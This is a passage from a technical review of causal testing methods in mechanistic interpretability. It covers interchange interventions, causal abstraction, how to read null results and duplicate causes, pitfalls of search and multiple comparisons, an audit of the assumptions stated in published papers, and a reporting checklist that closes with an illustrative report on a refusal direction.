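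The edit's size relative to the activation also changed during training. Xun's main comparison adds a vector of length 1. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the same edit went from about 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. Xun reports no effect at other strengths in the null cases, so the change in relative size is less likely to explain them. But neither steering nor probing tests whether the input's own effect passes through the direction. Xun could have tested this by swapping the direction's value between prompts at each checkpoint.

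### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* is a value swap that tests whether a model follows an explicit algorithm. Researchers first propose the algorithm's steps and the model component that stores the result of each step. They then replace one stored result with its value from another input and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

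For example, suppose a model adds three numbers, a + b + c. The team thinks the model first adds a and b, stores the sum in a certain component, and then adds c. The original input is 2 + 3 + 4, and the donor input is 5 + 1 + 8. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should change the stored sum from 5 to 6 and the answer from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. The table shows what the team would see if the component held something else.

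| What the component holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 9 |
| a | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| b | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| a + b | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| b + c | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| The final answer | 14 |

The predicted answer, 10, differs from both the original answer and the donor's. An edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce 10, and copying the donor's finished answer would give 14. The test is therefore much stricter than checking whether the answer changes. It also gives evidence about the component's role, because the model has to combine the new sum with the original c to get 10.

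The team needs to choose inputs for which the two hypotheses predict different outputs. If the donor were 5 + 1 + 7, a component holding a + b would give 6 + 4 = 10, and one holding b + c would give 2 + 8 = 10, so the swap would succeed under both hypotheses.

The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if matching changes to both always produce matching results. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021. Checking every input and every combination of variables is usually impossible, so researchers test a sample and report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer predicted by the algorithm.

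A single successful swap is evidence for one variable, but a causal abstraction requires more, including that swaps of several variables at once have the predicted results. Han and colleagues found that their swap controlled the next name, but they don't claim to have isolated a decision variable, because they moved the whole activation vector and had no tested account of how the model reaches a decision.

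*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes the interchange test in a four-part protocol for evaluating a set of components. The other three tests ablate the components, replace everything outside them with reference activations, and measure effects on other behaviours. For the ablation and replacement tests, the review recommends comparing the components with an equal number of random ones. The interchange test most directly addresses whether an input's effect passes through the components, because only it gives them a value from another input and checks that the output changes to match.

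### What the benchmark has found

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has two tracks spanning four tasks and five models. The circuit track measures how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit preserves as the circuit grows, and scores methods higher if they preserve more with fewer parts. The causal variable track uses interchange interventions.

In the causal variable track, a researcher submits a location in the model and a *featurizer*, a function that re-expresses the activations there in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The benchmark swaps their values between inputs, converts the result back into activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

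In the original results, methods that learned a featurizer from examples of the target variable did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without such examples, did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector. This supports treating sparse autoencoder features as candidate mediators that still need a causal test.

The benchmark then became the basis of an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on causal variables. Such methods can find variables that do not lie along a direction, such as one that the model represents as a position on a curve.

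The improvement is hard to interpret because, as work on the non-linear representation dilemma showed, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm. A better score could mean that the new methods describe the model more accurately, or that a more flexible featurizer does part of the computation itself. Testing on new inputs guards against a featurizer that memorises examples, but not against one that learns a general rule the model does not use. Researchers could check for this by fitting the same featurizer to a network with random weights, where the swaps should fail unless the featurizer is doing the computation.

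## Reading null results and reporting the claim

If a team swaps the value of M between two prompts and the behaviour stays the same, the result supports only the claim that this edit had no visible effect on these prompts. It does not rule out M as a mediator. The table lists other explanations for the null result and a follow-up test for each.

| Why the test might miss a real mediator | Follow-up |
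|---|---|
| Another component has the same effect | Remove both at once |
| Later layers compensate | Patch M while holding the later components at their original values |
| The variable spans several layers or tokens | Patch them as a group |
| The edit is too weak | Compare its size with the natural change in M, and try the same method on a variable with a known effect |
| The prompts don't isolate the variable | Repeat the test with better-matched prompts |
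| There are too few prompts | Report the interval around the estimate |

### Duplicate causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if we remove one rock at a time, neither seems to have caused the break. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

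The same thing can happen in a network whose response levels off. Suppose two neurons each add 0.9 to B, but B cannot exceed 1. With both neurons active, B is 1. Removing either one lowers B only to 0.9, so each scores 0.1 when tested alone, but removing both lowers B to 0. A team that keeps only components scoring above 0.2 would discard both neurons.

Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects usually add up, so each remains visible. The evidence was better for *preemption*, in which the second cause takes effect only when the first is absent, as with backup heads.

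Preemption can make any test of single components fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. To tell the two apart, the researchers measure each head's effect before and after removing the heads already known to matter, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, this ranking identified the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best ranking from the unmodified model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40. The method needs a known set of heads to remove, so it can't help a team whose search has found nothing.

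Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for duplicates by comparing the two directions of patching. They classed a connection as part of an OR gate if denoising detected it and noising didn't. Removing one such connection in GPT-2 small had little effect on the output, but the definition almost guarantees this. The connections entering an OR gate also nearly always came from heads with the same function, which is better evidence that they are duplicates.

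Duplicates also allow more than one circuit to fit the same behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a toy network that outputs 1 if either of two copies of the input is 1. A circuit with the first copy, the second, or both reproduces the network's ordinary outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the two that have a single copy. Setting each copy to 1 separately when the input is 0 settles the choice, because only the circuit with both copies predicts the result every time. A team that can't run such a test should report all the circuits that fit.

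### Weak edits and compensation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that every ablation has a strength, which researchers seldom measure. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, and averages 5 over the data set. The table shows how far three common edits move the neuron's value, as a share of the natural difference of 4 between the two statements.

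| Edit on the true statement | Value written | Share of the natural difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data-set average | 5 | 25% |
| Value from the false twin | 2 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 150% |

A null from the first edit would be weak evidence because the neuron barely moved. The second edit is the one that tests mediation.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation of compensation. In each of the four chat models they studied, which judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect. Many later components contributed against the verdict even in the unmodified model, and these contributions shrank roughly in proportion as the main signal weakened. Of 81 later directions, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three edit strengths predicted the contributions at new strengths with a median error of 9% of each direction's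 range.

For example, if a neuron adds 4 to the output and a later component subtracts a quarter of whatever the neuron adds, the net contribution is 3. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by 3, so the later component seems to have made up for part of the loss, although it still subtracts a quarter of whatever the neuron adds. The indirect effect through the neuron is 3, because an indirect effect includes everything downstream. It would be wrong to infer that the neuron itself contributes only 3, or nothing if the later component cancels it completely. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task and from directions chosen because they write words about truth or falsity, so other behaviours may differ.

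Some null results are still informative despite compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that repair is usually partial, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out.

### Spread-out variables, unsuitable prompts and small samples

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers five neighbouring layers together because the effect is spread across them. If each layer contributed 4 percentage points and the effects added up, testing the layers one at a time with a margin of error of 5 points could miss all of them, but testing them together would detect the combined 20 points.

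The choice of contrast prompts can also produce a null result. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for features that are more active on prompts showing a behaviour than on contrast prompts. For sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, the prompts were multiple-choice questions. Replacing the contrast prompts with ordinary web text or Wikipedia text reduced the steering effect to zero, because the method could no longer separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. For toxicity, the steering effect remained after the same change.

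Sample size is easier to check. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of a behaviour from 45% to 55%, and the team tests 40 separate prompts in each condition. The 95% interval around the difference extends about 22 points either way, so the team would detect this 10-point effect only about one time in seven. The team would need about 390 prompts per condition to detect it four times in five. Running the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces that number.

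"Not significant" is therefore a poor summary of a null result. The team should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and call any effect negligible only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. With an interval of −20 to 24, the effect could be negligible or large.

### When two links do not make a chain

A team that shows that A affects B and that B affects C has not shown that A affects C. Mueller gives a counterexample in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

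| Run | Boulder rolls (A) | Hiker ducks (B) | Hiker lives (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run without the boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary run with the boulder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boulder rolls, but the hiker can't duck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect of A on C is zero, since C is 1 in both ordinary runs. The natural indirect effect (NIE) through B is 1, because blocking the ducking lowers C from 1 to 0. The boulder's direct effect of −1 cancels this indirect effect. A team would never test B if it looked for mediators only where the total effect is large. If it tested only the links from A to B and from B to C, it would wrongly report that A changes C.

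The chain can also break because the two links involve different parts of B. Suppose an attention head's output carries both the topic of a prompt and its language. Changing the topic changes the head's output, and overwriting the head's whole output changes the language of the answer. These two results don't show that topic affects language. Researchers can avoid this mistake by copying into the head only the change that the topic produces.

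The inference from the two links is safe if A can produce every value of B and every route from A to C passes through B. Mueller argues that these conditions will rarely hold for single neurons, heads or features, because a network has many parallel routes. Every route does pass through the whole residual stream, but the stream is too large to explain much.

Dropping every component that lacks an effect on the final output can also remove the steps leading to a component that remains. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia 70M continues a numbered list, and their circuit contained a layer 3 feature for "the next item" with nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also included features for citations,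 which probably reflected the data more than the task. A team should therefore describe each connection as a local effect until it has tested the whole route.

### How a search creates positive results

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots seemed to predict human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its trained weights replaced by random numbers. Several combinations of a layer and a direction still correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05.

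A search over 32 layers, 20 directions and 5 strengths covers 3,200 combinations. If none had an effect, about 160 would still pass a 5% test. Picking the best result also exaggerates the size of the effect. If all 32 layers have a true effect of zero and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points, the best layer will show an effect of about 10 points on average.

Searches of this kind are common. A full sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) takes 110 steered runs for one behaviour. The winning layer may also be weak evidence of where a variable is. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), five steering methods chose layers 11, 11, 15, 21 and 25 of Qwen2.5-3B for the same concept, with validation scores between 0.835 and 0.864.

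Researchers sometimes choose a layer because it shows the phenomenon best. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared two layers of Gemma-2-27B and kept the one where the model resisted steering more often. The paper discloses this choice, so readers can treat the resistance rate as a best case. It also acknowledges that its choice of layer in another model could introduce bias.

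The usual remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets: one for building the direction or circuit, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for running the final test once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 examples for each task and model. With circuits required to come within 5 points of the original model's accuracy, all 96 passed on the data used to choose them, and 91 passed on the sealed test set.

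The inflation is sometimes small. For 12 models, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared probe scores at the chosen layer with scores from a separate test. The test score was lower in nine models, but the average absolute gap was 4.3% and the largest was 14.1%. Neighbouring layers had nearly equal scores, so the choice between them mattered little.

*Regimes* (2026), which studies automatic improvements to a question-answering system, warns that using one held-out set for several successive decisions can raise the false-positive rate. Splitting the data also can't remove a confounder that is present in every set. If harmful prompts are shorter in all three sets, a direction that tracks length will pass every stage.

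For that, the team needs a comparison in which the proposed explanation is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on several such comparisons, for example networks with random weights or data with shuffled labels. If B is the number of comparisons and b of them score at least as high as the real result, then:

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 comparisons score at least as high as the real result, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Each comparison must repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best layer. When the study applied this test to sentiment probes in the trained BERT, every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of networks with random weights. A network with random weights may have no behaviour to mediate, so shuffled labels are often the better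 comparison for an intervention.

### What the audit of published papers found

Even a well-tested effect supports a causal explanation only if its identification assumptions hold. Lin and Liu found no section on these assumptions in any paper they audited, either in the ten covered by one coder or in the thirty covered by two. Five of the ten treated a validation score, such as the share of behaviour that a circuit preserves, as support for a causal claim without separately stating assumptions, and three more did so in part.

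The table shows how often the two coders agreed on the thirty papers, and their agreement corrected for chance (κ).

| Question | Same answer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

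The answer to the last question was a clear "yes" for 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They argue that low agreement on the second question strengthens their case because it shows how hard it is to find assumptions in current papers, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

Apart from the hand-picked samples, the main weakness is that the coders judged the thirty papers from their titles and abstracts. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of thirty was almost inevitable. The ten papers are better evidence because the coder searched their main text.

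Some of those codes are open to dispute, because a paper can test an assumption without listing it as one. Lin and Liu coded Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit as having no test that could refute its claim. But Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, and reported that it wasn't.

### The assumptions and the proposed norm

Lin and Liu list assumptions for four families of methods.

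| Method | What has to be true | Why a good score doesn't establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The components cover all the causal routes, the patch opens no dormant route, and the output measure captures the behaviour | The effect may pass through a dormant or parallel route |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own, can't be divided further, stand for one concept each, and include everything that matters | Steering shows that a feature has an effect, not that it is the right unit |
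| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives intervention, and the search found a real match | A flexible search can produce a false match |
| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a small part of the network, ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects the concept | A null may mean that the information is spread out |

Their proposed norm has five parts. Authors would:

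1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. number the assumptions in the main text, with the reasons for believing each
4. test each core assumption, vary it, or name a finding that would count against it
5. explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed

Stating an assumption is useful even when it can't be tested. Nobody can check every possible route through a large model, but readers who are told that a claim depends on having found them all will know that one new backup route would weaken it. Economists already expect authors to state such assumptions. Lin and Liu point out that this hasn't ended disputes over causal claims in economics, but it has made clear what the disputes are about.

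Disclosure also takes space, and authors may paste the same paragraph into every paper, a risk Lin and Liu acknowledge. Because the norm applies only to causal claims, authors could avoid it by replacing "causes" with "is linked to" while expecting readers to draw the same conclusion. A long list of assumptions may make a weak experiment look careful. Lin and Liu offer no evidence that results hold up better in later work when papers state their assumptions.

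The norm works best when authors list the assumptions that their particular claim needs. "This is the circuit" requires the assumption that the chosen components cover every route, but "34 of the 85 points pass through this direction" does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats the indirect effect as well defined, because the researcher specifies both the model and the intervention, but says that a large effect does not identify the component as *the* location of the mechanism. It would also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. For a mediation claim, one paragraph that names two or three relevant assumptions and tests one of them is probably more useful than a full section that tests none.

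### A checklist for authors and reviewers

| Topic | Authors should report | Reviewers should worry if |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | X, M, Y and the quantity they estimated | A patching result becomes "the mechanism" |
| Prompts | How the prompts in a pair differ, and what they share | The two kinds of prompt come from different sources |
| Reading | The share of prompts the model can restate in each condition | Harmful prompts in an unusual encoding have no benign counterparts |
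| Intervention | The value written, the location, and the edit's size relative to the natural change | The edit is far larger than any change X produces |
| Effect | The NIE and the pure indirect effect (PIE), with intervals | The team patched in only one direction |
| Output | Failed outputs in every arm, and the bounds | Failed outputs disappear from the analysis |
| Controls | Several comparison edits of equal size | The only control is one random direction |
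| By-products | A blocking or value-swap experiment | The case rests on a probe and steering |
| Search | Everything the team tried, and the data behind each choice | The same prompts chose the layer and produced the result |
| Nulls | The interval, the smallest effect of interest, and a check that the method can detect a known effect | "No effect" means only p > 0.05 |
| Assumptions | What the claim requires, and which parts the team tested | No result could count against the claim |

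### A model report

Suppose the team studying a refusal direction in layer 15 has 600 matched pairs of requests. It could report an invented partial result like this:

> On these matched English requests, part of the effect of harmfulness on refusal passes through one direction in the layer 15 residual stream. We fitted the direction on 200 pairs, chose the layer from 16 candidates on another 200, and tested it once on the remaining 200. The model refused 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, a total effect of 85 points (95% interval 80 to 90). Giving each harmless request its twin's value along the direction raised refusals to 39%, a PIE of 34 points (27 to 41). Giving each harmful request its twin's value lowered refusals to 78%, an NIE of 12 points (7 to 17), so other components can apparently replace much of this direction's contribution. The PIE was 41 points on the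 pairs we used to choose the layer, and we rely on the lower figure from the test pairs. Twenty covariance-matched directions and ten directions fitted to shuffled labels, with edits of equal size, raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 6 points. We counted four unreadable patched answers to harmless requests as non-refusals; counting them as refusals would raise the PIE to 36 points. The model could restate both requests in 198 pairs, and leaving out the other two changed neither indirect effect by more than 1 point. The same test in layer 20 gave a PIE of 1 point (−3 to 5), which we consider negligible because we had set 5 points as the smallest effect of interest. We did not measure the NIE there or patch layer 20 together with other layers, so it may still contribute in combination. Our claim assumes that the requests in each pair differ only in harmfulness, and that the patch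 uses a route the model normally uses. The first assumption is less secure, because 188 of the 200 harmful requests ask for something illegal. If the direction had no effect on requests that are harmful but legal, we would describe it as tracking illegality. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same token raised refusals by 61 points, which is consistent with the second assumption but does not prove it. When we placed 100 new pairs inside long documents, the PIE was 15 points (7 to 23). We have not tested other languages or models, and we do not claim that this direction is the model's refusal mechanism.
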